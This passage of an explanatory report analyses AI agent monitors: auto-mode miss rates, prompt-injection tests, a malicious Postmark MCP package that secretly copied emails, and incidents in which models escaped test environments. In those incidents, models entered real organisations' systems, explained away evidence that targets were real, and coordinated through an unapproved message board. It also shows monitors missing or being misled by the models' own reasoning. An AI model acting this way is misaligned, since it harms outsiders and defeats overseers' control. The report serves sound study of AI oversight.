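| 10,000 real calls by employees' agents | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
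| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant one for a misbehaving agent because it was measured on actions from real sessions. There were only 52 of these actions, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The specification here is what the user meant, which no tool's declaration contains. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

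A false alarm usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 2% of the blocks would be correct, but most of the work would continue. The system prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained at least one block, but the published figures don't show how many of these blocks were mistakes.

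Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed, so combining the two would have raised the detection rate only to 89.6%. People might do better with a few requests instead of dozens, but the experiment didn't test this.

Other tests give very different miss rates. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve the model, the model's miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of the missed actions were file edits that the fixed rules let through before the model could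 check them. The gap between the two tests shows how much the miss rate depends on the chosen cases, and neither test measures the miss rate in ordinary use.

Another test shows why the attack success rate without a monitor matters. The company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several agents. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when these models ran without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that automatic review helps. With OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, the attack success rate fell from 19.0% to 5.8%.

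Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing. The comparison also excludes sessions that the software didn't flag. The experiment with testers is stronger evidence that manual approval works badly, because it tested the human and the model on the same commands.

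Auto mode has also stopped agents during ordinary work inside Anthropic. In one case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The monitor blocked the public upload and asked the user what to do. There was no attacker and both tools worked as intended, but the agent departed from what its user wanted.

### The Postmark server

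Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025, someone published an MCP server under its name on npm. The tool sent emails as expected until version 1.0.16, which secretly sent a copy of every message to an outside address. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. OSV's public vulnerability record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms that version 1.0.16 was the one that turned malicious.

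The agents that used this tool called it properly. They asked it to send an email to a given recipient, and it did. But the tool departed from its advertised job, and its publisher had misrepresented who was behind it. The hidden address was in the tool's code, not the agent's request, so a monitor that checked only the request would have had nothing to flag. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, notes that the agent simply received a report of success.

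Koi found the attack because its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour when the new version appeared, and its researchers then read the code. But Koi sells the software and doesn't report how many harmless updates it also flags.

The published accounts don't show whether monitoring the user's machine would have detected the copies. If the tool added the extra recipient to a message it was already sending through Postmark, it may not have contacted any new server. The extra recipient should still have appeared in email logs, which Koi advises users to check.

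It is also unclear how much harm the package did. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth of them were in active use, and guessed that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The assumption about active use has no published support. Paubox, a company that sells secure email, gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first appearance to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, whereas Koi presents the case as a warning about tools that turn malicious after months of good service. If ThaiCERT's dates are right, the publisher built up trust through 15 versions in about two days, so the number of earlier versions was a poor sign of reliability. An operator who had kept an approved earlier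 version would still have avoided the malicious change.

### Security tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that used an unapproved message board to coordinate the attack over several days.

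The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The first two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator, the company found a fourth incident, which its original search had missed because it left out some of the runs with internet access.

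All four incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the model access, and it treated real systems as part of the exercise.

The environment therefore didn't match its description, much as an MCP tool can fail to match its declaration. It is less clear which specification the models broke, because their task was to attack and the instructions didn't state which systems were in bounds. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend.

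By September Anthropic had changed its assessment, judging that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly to complete the task. It also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based only on what the models wrote. Although the models broke no written limit on where to look, they did violate an expectation that they shouldn't harm outsiders.

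Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so didn't work. Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which kept insisting that it was in a simulation.

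Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with changed evidence to see what affected the models' behavior. With the original evidence, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Evidence that the company was real hardly changed that rate. A notice that access was forbidden reduced it to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the user reduced it to zero. A clear statement of what was in bounds would probably have prevented much of this incident. For Mythos 5, stronger evidence that the systems were real had little effect until it was unambiguous.

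False conditions can't explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

### Which monitors would have raised an alarm

Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of the first three incidents. The percentages are shares of the model's actions:

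| Model | Auto mode would have blocked | An offline monitor would have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | about 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | about 50% |
| Internal research model | 7% | share not published |

The offline monitor is a language model that reads the record after the run, including the agent's reasoning. In the Mythos 5 case, that reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. This supports the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from auto mode. But the explanations sometimes help. The offline monitor would probably have missed the internal model's incident if the model hadn't written that it had caused harm.

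Auto mode's rate for the internal model may have been low because its instructions were not to block the intended activities of a security exercise, and this run looked like an ordinary exercise. A monitor that relies on a false description of the environment can make the same mistake as the agent.

Monitors designed to stop misuse for hacking would have blocked all three runs, but they triggered on the exercise's instructions, before the models had done anything. They would therefore block legitimate security tests too, so Anthropic doesn't use them for such tests. Anthropic also says its new monitors for escapes from test environments catch these behaviours reliably, but it built them after the first incidents came to light.

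### Cases that nobody reports

Published incidents are the ones that somebody noticed and chose to describe. Koi happened to be watching the package, and Anthropic searched only because another company had disclosed an incident. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, so other break-ins have probably gone undetected.

Companies also decide what outsiders may read. Anthropic published the record of the Mythos 5 run but withheld others to protect the organisations affected. Outside review helps, but its terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, which covered a different document. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers know this only because the review was published. Anthropic has promised METR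 much wider access for the investigation of the four incidents.

Case reports rarely include the number of runs that went well, so a monitor's operator can't get the base rate they need from them. Anthropic's search is a partial exception. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, far below the 8% of bad runs that some benchmarks assume. But these runs were exercises in which a model was told to attack something, and the incidents required a faulty environment, so the rate in ordinary work could be much higher or lower. Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million records of many kinds and found no further incident as serious. However, software selected the 9.2 million records that a model then reviewed, and either the software or the model could have missed incidents.
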